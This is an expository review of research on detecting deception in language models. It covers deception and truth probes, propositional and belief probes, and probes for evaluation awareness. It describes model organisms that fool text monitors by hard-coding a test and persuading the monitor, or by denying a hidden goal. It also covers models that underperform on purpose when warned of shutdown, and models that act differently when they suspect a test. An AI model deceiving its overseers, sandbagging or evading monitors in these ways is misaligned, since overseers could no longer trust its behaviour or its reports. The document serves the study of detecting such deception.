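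Berger first checked whether small models can mislead without lying. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a lie and a statement that was true but misleading. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Given two examples and an instruction to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading option 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it 22 times, fewer than expected by chance.

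Berger then trained truth probes, which learn from true and false statements instead of honest and dishonest instructions. One version learned from bare sentences, and the other learned from sentences that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer that each probe flagged.

| Model and training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
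| Llama, sentences | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama, dialogues | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Mistral, sentences | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral, dialogues | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |
| Gemma, sentences | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |

With bare sentences, all three probes missed many more misleading truths than lies. The gap was smaller with dialogues, and Berger suggests that these probes may have learned something about deceptiveness as well as falsity. But the line about predators is also an odd reply to a question about hippos. A probe that detects irrelevant answers would flag it too, along with any harmless change of subject. Berger didn't include harmless irrelevant answers, so the result doesn't show whether the probes responded to deceptiveness or irrelevance.

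The probes also can't have detected an intent to deceive in the detection test, because the models had no goal of misleading anyone and only processed answers that Berger had prepared. For future work, Berger proposes a method closer to the definition of deception, which would probe separately for what a model takes to be true and what it expects its listener to believe, and flag answers that would create a false belief.

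### Intent, falsity, instruction or topic

In most training data for deception probes, the dishonest examples differ from the honest ones in several ways at once. They may have a different instruction, a false answer, a deceptive character and more talk of deceit. A test can separate the effects of these differences only if it changes one while holding the others fixed.

Gupta and colleagues tested deception probes on answers that were false but not meant to deceive. They had models complete factual sentences sarcastically, as a medieval farmer, as an alien who had just landed on Earth, or in a game of "Wrong Answers Only". They labelled all of these answers honest, but two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrongly flagged such answers as deceptive. These errors would be expected if the probes detected falsehood or role-play rather than intent to deceive.

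von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the answer from the instruction. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. They collected true answers from the same models in their ordinary role as assistants. In the first test, each answer followed its own system prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second, the team placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

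A third test made telling the truth conflict with following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule by using round brackets, while the wrong answer followed it. The table shows AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones, for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
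|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained with the standard recipe (first row) scored below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. Cundy and Gleave's data (fourth row) pair a true and a false answer with the same prompt, and the score of the probe trained on them hardly changed. But that probe did worst on the bracket test, so it seems to have learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies lying in a model trained to be honest.

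Obedience may also help explain the reversed scores for hazardous knowledge. A model that falsely denies knowing how to make something dangerous is roughly following its safety training. A probe that treated disobedience as deception would therefore score an honest admission, which goes against that training, as more deceptive than the denial. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Moustafa and colleagues instead suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

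The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt demands a wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts. The team designed the data to remove that shortcut, so the probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, but it also did best with the characters, which weren't in its training data. However, the team counts as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. Gupta and colleagues would call the same statement honest. If the new probe works as intended, it should flag every false answer in their sarcasm and wrong-answer tests. Whether those flags count as errors depends on whether a developer wants to catch false content or attempts to deceive.

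Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why the training data alone may not settle what a probe measures. In this study, a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either. With rivals, they are always opposites, and the same probe's two scores must satisfy

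AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A probe's AUROC below 0.5 is not by itself evidence that a model is hiding what it knows. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on the ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt states the true answer, so the second probe may have found a copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that other researchers' low scores have the same cause.

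*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) applies the strictest control, comparing lies with honest denials in exactly the same wording. A direction for what the model knows separated the two on Llama and Mistral but failed on Gemma, which had only 34 such lies. It barely separated them on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.602, when the paper treats 0.584 as the upper limit of chance. Directions for the model's persona didn't separate them on Qwen at all. Where the knowledge direction works, it therefore captures something beyond the reply's text. But it shows that the model knows something it is denying, which is only part of what makes a denial a lie.

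Together, these controls suggest that the standard probe depends heavily on the instruction and on whether the answer complies with it. Probes trained on better data mostly track falsity. None of these tests isolates intent. Isolating it would require two answers with the same prompt, wording and underlying knowledge, only one of which was intended to mislead. It's hard to see how researchers could produce such a pair and be sure of the intent.

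### FAR.AI's case for looking inside anyway

The main alternative is a second language model that reads the first model's output and reports anything suspicious. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods based on activations are still more promising. FAR.AI built three models to show how a monitor limited to text can fail.

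The first model judged transcripts accurately, except that it always approved its own when they contained help with biological weapons, and it recognised these without any marking. The second solved a programming task by hard-coding the answer to the only test, then added an argument that persuaded a weaker monitor to accept the solution, even though the monitor had instructions to look for hard-coding. The third worked the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics and convincingly denied having any such goal. A probe has no preferences that another model could appeal to, and it takes very little compute to run.

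FAR.AI's central argument is that to deceive strategically, a model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A model can learn to answer "No" automatically when someone asks whether it is misaligned, but it probably needs these representations to lie only when it won't get caught, or to justify suspicious behaviour convincingly. FAR.AI also expects ordinary reinforcement learning to teach models to fool text monitors sooner than probes, because models would lose abilities if they suppressed representations they rely on, and because training puts more pressure on what they write than on how they represent it.

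The argument gives good reason to think that there is a state to find, but less reason to trust any particular probe. The high scores of probes trained and tested within one setting are consistent with such a state, although shortcuts in the data could also produce them. The team concedes that a probe can pick out the wrong representation, and that a text monitor may handle new situations better because it starts with broad knowledge of the world. The team recommends using both probes and text monitors.

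FAR.AI mainly wants lie detectors for tests before a model's release, where false alarms matter less because developers can check each flagged answer. Missed lies matter more, because a test for dangerous abilities has to catch a model that denies having hazardous knowledge or deliberately does badly. The probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on ordinary lies ranked most answers the wrong way round when tested on denials of hazardous knowledge. The standard probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested was barely better than guessing at detecting deliberately bad performance.

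## Truth probes: reading what a model believes

A monitor has to identify what a model believes to tell its lies from its mistakes, but a fixed list of concepts is badly suited to beliefs. A belief is about a whole statement, and the number of possible statements grows much faster than the number of concepts in them. For example, 100 names, 50 countries and the relation "lives in" are 151 concepts, but they form 100 × 50 = 5,000 statements like "Alice lives in Laos". Adding "not" doubles this to 10,000, and adding "believes" brings the total to over a million, because each of the 100 people can believe any of the 10,000 statements.

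Labels for the parts of a statement don't help much in telling what a model believes. The Atlas annotator would probably give "Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru" the same labels if the two countries were swapped. Chalmers also distinguishes between concept, statement and attitude, and on that distinction even a label for the right statement wouldn't show whether the model believes it.

Researchers have mostly worked on these two gaps separately. Propositional probes recover the statements that a model has taken from a text. Truth probes test whether the model treats a given statement as true.

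### Who lives where

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) build statements out of concept detectors. Their passages describe two people, giving each person's name, country, occupation and favourite food. For each of these four categories, they apply a probe to the activations at every token, and it returns either a value, such as "Laos", or nothing.

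The harder step is to work out which country goes with which name. Earlier work had found that the activations for such words are roughly a sum of two parts:

Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₁, Z(Laos) = f(Laos) + c₁,
Z(Bob) = f(Bob) + b₂, Z(Peru) = f(Peru) + c₂.

The f part represents the word itself, and the b or c part shows what it belongs with. Feng and colleagues looked for a similarity measure that is high for b₁ with c₁ and low for b₁ with c₂. They first erased the pairing by moving b₁ and b₂ to their midpoint, and c₁ and c₂ to theirs, so that the model did no better than chance at choosing between Laos and Peru when asked where Alice lives. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the pairing. When they swapped only this part of the activations between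 two names, the model's answers swapped too.

The finished probe matches each country, occupation and food to the name it fits best. For 100 names and 50 countries, this method would need 150 directions and one measure of pairing instead of 5,000 separate probes.

The team trained the probes on template sentences and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. The table compares the probes with direct questioning of the model, Tulu 2 13B, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of statements in both the correct set and the recovered set, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the correct set has six statements and a probe proposes six, five of them right, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

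| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer these wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction and the training both ruined the model's answers, but the probe still recovered most of the facts. A control experiment replaced the subspace used to pair concepts with a random one. The concept detectors still worked almost perfectly on the template sentences, but without the correct pairing the index fell to 0.33, the score for getting three statements out of six right.

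The probes cannot yet provide a general log of statements. They recovered all six facts in only 55% of the short stories, while asking the model directly recovered them in 93%. When a passage had three people, the measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. In a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were still biased, though less than the model's answers, so the model sometimes seems to pair things wrongly even before it answers.

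Facts that change are likely to be even harder to read with a probe. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B on passages in which objects move in and out of boxes. It found no consistent overall record, in the final token's activations, of which objects were in which box. A probe for an agent's session log would have the same difficulty, because files and records change all the time.

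Propositional probes also don't identify the model's attitude to a statement. A language model processes text in order, so its activations on a passage can't depend on a question that comes later. This helps to explain why the probes were so robust, but it also means they show what the model took from the passage, and would presumably recover the same statements from a novel as from a police report. For the data assistant, such a probe might show that the model registered the deletion when it read the log. That would make an innocent oversight less likely, but it wouldn't show that the model still had the deletion in mind when it wrote its report.

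### Looking for truth without labels

Truth probes began as an attempt to find a model's beliefs without labeling statements as true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and entered it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activations for both versions and subtracted the average of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

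[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Neither term of the loss uses the correct answer. The left-hand term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the right-hand term penalizes unconfident answers. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS scored 83.8% on the same model, slightly more than without the misleading examples. CCS could therefore find a different answer from the one the model gave. However, some datasets involved classifying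 reviews as positive or negative, or articles by topic, so "truth" sometimes meant little more than a correct classification.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with plain factual sentences and their negations, where it was right 50% to 57% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, because CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true" and researchers score it whichever way gives the higher accuracy. The probes still reached a very low loss. On the last layer, a probe gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", which subtracting each group's average activations should have prevented.

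Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better preparation of the data might remove this shortcut. Their more serious objection is that consistency can't single out truth in any case. For any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" would be just as consistent as a probe for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also showed by experiment that methods of this kind can pick up some other prominent feature of the text instead of truth. They expected future methods without labels to have the same trouble separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

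Labels alone didn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On a subject left out of the training, it classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly. But on scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% when the statements contained a "not". Even after they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

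### The geometry of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023) offer an explanation for failures like this in *The Geometry of Truth*. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Beijing is in China" may detect that Beijing and China are closely associated, and adding "not" doesn't change that association. So they built simple datasets that separate truth from other properties. Among negated statements about cities, for example, the true ones tended to be less probable text (a correlation of −0.63), because a model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

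At one of the layers Marks and Tegmark examined in Llama 2 13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for their negations. True and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction from statements that one is smaller. In the 70B model, both kinds of number statement separated in the same direction. They conclude that larger models develop a more general representation of truth. Training a probe on statements together with their opposites helped it transfer to other material.

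In both of these models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. Topic labels couldn't separate the true statements from the false ones, because all of them are about Spanish vocabulary. For example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'" is false, but replacing "giraffe" with "nose" makes it true without changing the topic.

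Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed it two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to judge, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement or subtracted it at the end of a true one. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

(D_false, changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

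If the average is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that, with the direction added, the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives the effects on the Spanish statements, which the probes hadn't been trained on. The "difference of means" is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

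| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

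All the methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means usually had the largest effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

The last row casts doubt on the claim that these directions represent truth. Its direction comes from text that is neither true nor false, in which the final word is either likely or unlikely. That direction classified truth poorly on several other datasets, but it still changed many verdicts here. It may have worked because true Spanish statements are nearly always the more probable ones in this dataset (the correlation is 0.95). Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where true statements tend to be the less probable ones, would have given stronger evidence. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial facts can't separate "true" from "commonly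 believed" or "easy to verify".

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for counting a probe's output as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right where the model can be expected to know the answer, since otherwise beliefs couldn't help explain why the model does so well. Coherence means that it should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. For example, a model that believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also believe "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that the same method of reading it should work across subjects. Use means that it should affect what the model writes, as a belief would.

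An example from their earlier paper shows why use is required. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. Similarly, a probe can be accurate by turning information in the activations into correct answers that the model never uses.

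The published evidence on the main methods looks roughly like this:

| Method | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probes | good on plain statements | fails on "not" | fair across subjects | not shown |
| CCS | moderate at first, near chance on LLaMA 30B | built into training, but met by detecting "not" | some transfer between tasks | shown for TRUE/FALSE verdicts |
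| Difference of means | high on simple facts in larger models | improves with size and with opposites in training | good across simple datasets | strongest for TRUE/FALSE verdicts |
| Propositional probes | high for two people | no way to express "not" | one measure for three relations | shown for answers about the passage |

Probes most often fall short on coherence. A propositional probe would probably pair Greg with Peru in "Greg doesn't live in Peru" too, since it can't record the negation. Uniformity matters most for monitoring, because researchers can train a probe only on settled questions, but a safety team wants to use it where nobody knows the answer or the model may be hiding something. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a direction that reverses from one subject to another as a failure of uniformity. The deception probes that ranked honest admissions of hazardous knowledge as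 more deceptive than false denials have this problem.

The evidence that models use these representations is still narrow, because Marks and Tegmark only asked the model for a verdict on the same statement whose representation they had altered. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, in which a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false made the model recommend the newspaper, the model would be using the belief to give advice. They note that comprehensive tests of this kind don't exist yet, partly because nobody knows enough about how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output.

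### Whose belief is it?

A model also has to represent beliefs that it doesn't share. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a person either sees or misses an important event. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, either with Noor watching or without her seeing. Zhu and colleagues paired each version with the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or the same statement about oat milk. This gives four cases, in which the statement is true or false in the story and Noor does or doesn't believe it.

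The researchers trained linear probes on each of Mistral 7B's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. From many heads, the probes could predict whether the statement was true in the story. For most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but for a group in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80%. If a head carried only two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, a linear probe could reach at most 75%. This is because Noor believes the statement when both answers are yes or both are no, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. The better heads therefore seem to carry Noor's belief itself, although picking the best of many heads somewhat inflates their scores.

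Changing these activations changed the model's answers. On questions about characters with false beliefs, Mistral chose correctly between two options only 33% of the time. Steering towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised its accuracy to 66%, while steering in a random direction made no difference. Steering towards false belief also lowered accuracy for characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%, so some of the gain may have come from a general tendency to treat characters as mistaken.

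The evidence for the "self" in the paper's title is weaker. Zhu and colleagues treat an all-knowing spectator's viewpoint as the model's own belief, but the label for that viewpoint only records what happened in the story. The pitcher of milk is fictional, so there is no real pitcher for the model to have a belief about. To separate the model's beliefs from the facts of the story, they would need stories that contradict the real world, such as one in which Paris belongs to Germany. A model could then represent what a character believes, what is true in the story and what is true in reality. Only the last would be useful for detecting a lie about the real world.

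The way models track such beliefs is another problem for lists of concepts. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believed a container held. They then copied the activations at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, tea came first and was the right answer. The story they copied into had beer first and coffee second, and its right answer was coffee.

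Copying activations from the layers after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 consistently made it answer "beer", which was the right answer in neither story. At that stage, the activations contained something like a pointer to the first drink mentioned, which the model looked up a few layers later. They didn't yet contain the name of a drink, so a probe for "tea" would have found nothing useful there. A library could include the label "first drink mentioned", but that would mean beer in one story and tea in the other, so the label wouldn't identify the drink without the story's text.

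### Does the truth survive an order to lie?

A truth probe is useful as a lie detector only if its reading stays the same when the model lies. If the reading changes along with the answer, lies will look like sincere beliefs. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models judged factual statements "True" or "False" after being told to be honest, told to answer incorrectly or given a neutral instruction. On simple positive statements, Llama was right 97% of the time when told to be honest and 10% when told to deceive.

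Probes predicted the model's answer well under all three instructions (honest, neutral and deceptive), most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. In Llama, the average SAE features stayed very similar between the honest and neutral instructions across all layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive instruction shifted them sharply, mainly between layers 10 and 16. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the fact and later layers select the opposite answer.

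This may be correct, but their probes can't show it. They trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer that instruction called for. When the model is told to lie, that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its output is reversed. The probes would therefore do equally well whether the model's representation of truth stayed the same or reversed. A better test would be to train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. The shift in the SAE features isn't conclusive either, because the researchers didn't change the activations to see which features affect the answer.

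Other results suggest that probes can still read the truth when a model answers wrongly. Giving UnifiedQA misleading examples didn't reduce the accuracy of CCS, and propositional probes still worked after the model was instructed to answer the opposite. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on simple facts also worked when the model played characters with false beliefs. In all these cases, though, something in the prompt caused the wrong answers.

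### Accuracy and transfer in 2026

Accuracy is no longer the main difficulty for truth probes on large models when the statements are short and the facts are settled, and a probe trained on one subject often works on another. Probes transfer much less reliably to a model that lies for other reasons. *Did you lie?* set out to test detectors on models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say, and found that most existing models trained for such tests don't meet that standard. The paper introduced 13 newly trained models that reason in writing before they answer, and used this reasoning as evidence of what they believed.

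When a prompt told models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models, much as Marks and Tegmark's probes had improved with model size. But when models had been trained to lie, every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of output words did much worse. One possible reason is that a model told to lie has to work out the true answer in order to avoid it, whereas a model trained on the same lie many times might produce it without representing the truth at that moment. A truth probe would then find nothing in the activations to detect, even though the model could still state the fact in another context. Another possibility is that the activations still represent the truth, but in a direction the probe never learned.

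Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe with more than two possible labels. It also uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that flags predictions too uncertain to rely on. Both changes make sense for a lie detector, because a probe that must label every statement true or false will do so even when the statement is about a person the model has no information about. If the model then makes a confident claim about that person, the probe may misclassify a guess as a lie.

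Even a better truth probe would detect only some deception. Berger found that such probes often miss statements that are true but misleading. Someone would also have to choose which statements to test. A safety team can test whether a model believes it deleted two hundred rows only if the team already suspects a deletion. Propositional probes could in principle suggest statements to check, but so far they work only in small worlds whose names, places and relations the researchers have listed in advance.

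## Evaluation awareness: a test-like text or a model that suspects a test

Anyone who uses a truth probe has to choose a statement to check. "Someone is testing me" is an obvious candidate because safety teams learn most of what they know about a model from tests. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

Evaluation awareness is the model state closest to a topic. A library can easily include "exams and benchmarks", and test prompts tend to look alike, with four lettered options or an invented company where the model gets an unusually convenient chance to delete evidence. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which the best models distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with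 about 0.92 for people. Much of the evidence of a test is therefore in the text, where an annotator could find it.

The topic of a text may still not match the model's belief about whether it is being tested. When a teacher asks a model to write a quiz, the request is about exams, but nobody is testing the model. A well-made test looks like an ordinary request. The model can be wrong about its situation in either case.

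### Asking Llama whether it is in a test

Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test may make it suspect one, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their most useful training set had 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. They ran each question once with each answer and used the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" as the probe.

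This probe learned what distinguishes a "yes" about testing from a "no". Both versions have the same prompt, so it can't have learned the format of test prompts from its training data. The researchers supplied both answers, so it didn't learn from a model that suspected a test either.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which are labelled as coming from testing or from real use. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and special-character count 0.598. Five other probes, trained on different contrasts, scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The team chose each probe's layer by its score on this dataset, which slightly inflates all six scores. They preferred the yes/no probe because it transferred best to other material, including school mathematics problems, graduate science questions and real users' requests.

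However, length and special characters are crude measures of format, and some of the probe's errors suggest that format mattered. It flagged real requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as a request for the three least common values in a list.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It flagged 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of the role-playing scenarios and 37.0% of a set of short questions that reward lying. They take this as a sign that current tests look artificial to models, which may well be true. But transcripts in which the scripted assistant behaved deceptively tended to get more test-like scores than honest ones, even though both are equally artificial, so the probe seems to respond partly to the content.

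Steering gave little support to the idea that Llama uses this direction. The team took 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, of which Llama normally answered 58.6% correctly. A prompt warning that it was being evaluated and would be shut down if it seemed too competent reduced this to 15.6%. They measured how much of the loss each intervention reversed:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%).

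Steering with the probe recovered less than 5%, while telling the model that it was actually deployed recovered 83%. The best of 15 SAE features recovered 25%, little more than the 22% that random guessing would recover by getting a quarter of the four-option questions right. A feature labelled "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" recovered 21.8%, about the same as guessing. The successful features may simply have disrupted the model's effort to pick wrong answers, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that steering may only have added noise.

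The two features whose labels mentioned testing were "Testing and verification phases in software development discussions" and "Technical testing procedures and methodologies". Both labels name topics, and neither refers to a model being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, extended this kind of probing to 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that awareness grows with size according to a power law. The score is

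|AUROC − 0.5|,

so a probe that ranks tests below ordinary prompts, with an AUROC of 0.2, counts as much as one with 0.8. This is reasonable for asking whether the activations contain a difference, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.2 would fail. The score also can't exceed 0.5, so the power law has to break down at some size. The paper hopes to forecast deceptive behaviour from the trend, which goes much too far, because a model can recognise a test and behave as usual. Larger models may also represent the layout of a prompt more clearly, and if the probes responded to layout, the trend could look the same.

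### A user's question in the format of an exam

Devbunova tested for this confound by varying a prompt's origin and format separately. The exam questions came from three standard benchmarks and the ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. She had a language model rewrite some of the ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests without the usual format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

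She trained one set of probes on exam questions and ordinary requests of matched length, and another set on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the probes flagged as a test at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Exam questions | Lines from test dialogues | Users' requests | Users' requests in exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and users' requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
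| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The probe in the upper row was detecting the exam format. It flagged almost none of the requests that were rewritten in a formal academic tone with their structure unchanged, so formality alone didn't trigger it. A library label such as "multiple-choice questions" would probably have produced much the same results.

However, the 94.5% doesn't prove that the probe missed what the model believed about a prompt's origin, because the labels record only the actual origin. Devbunova counts these flags as errors because the requests originally came from users. But a model given a question with four lettered options has good reason to suspect a test, wherever it came from.

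The second probe may have learned to recognise the style of each collection of prompts, since it was trained and tested on the same four. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as having recovered a genuine signal of context, which seems too generous. The opening line of a dialogue, with no question attached, seems to contain little that would identify it as part of a test. Testing the probe on a new collection of free-form tests would help to settle whether it learned style or context. Neither of Devbunova's probes flagged any of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used safety tests.

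A cleaner control would keep the task and format the same and change only the evidence about whether the model is being tested. For example, the same multiple-choice question could come from a benchmark or from a student asking for homework help, and the same agent task could appear with or without convincing signs of deployment, such as a real customer's order history. A third version of each task should mention testing without implying that the model is being tested, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the word "benchmark".

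*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses less closely matched texts. Across six open-weight models, it compares conversations from real users with tests from collections such as TruthfulQA, so differences in format could help a probe tell them apart.

Another approach is to predict whether the model is aware of a test, rather than where the prompt came from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests this on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a trait in order to study it. It uses ten probes to predict whether the model will emit a marker that stands in for its awareness. The best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks, measured just before the model began to reason, and its result on two of the four was compatible with chance. Four directions made from contrasting prompts had medians between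 0.45 and 0.56. One of these directions reached 0.931 on a set of hard reasoning problems but fell below 0.5 on real users' conversations, so testing it only on the reasoning problems would have made it look excellent.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the features for fakes

Anthropic found its features by looking at what training had changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company trained an SAE on the model's middle layer during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then compared an early version with the final model on several safety tests, including honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody will notice. Four of the features that had become more active stood out:

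| Label | Texts that activate it | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | false statements, made-up terms | "fake", "fraud", "suspicious" |
| Fictional content and entities | fiction | "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text | boilerplate and nonsense | "lorem" |
| Rationalism and AI safety | discussions of AI safety and related websites | "AI", "Reddit" |

For one set of honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the increase. Most features in the SAE were labeled automatically, but people labeled these four after looking at the texts and words in the table.

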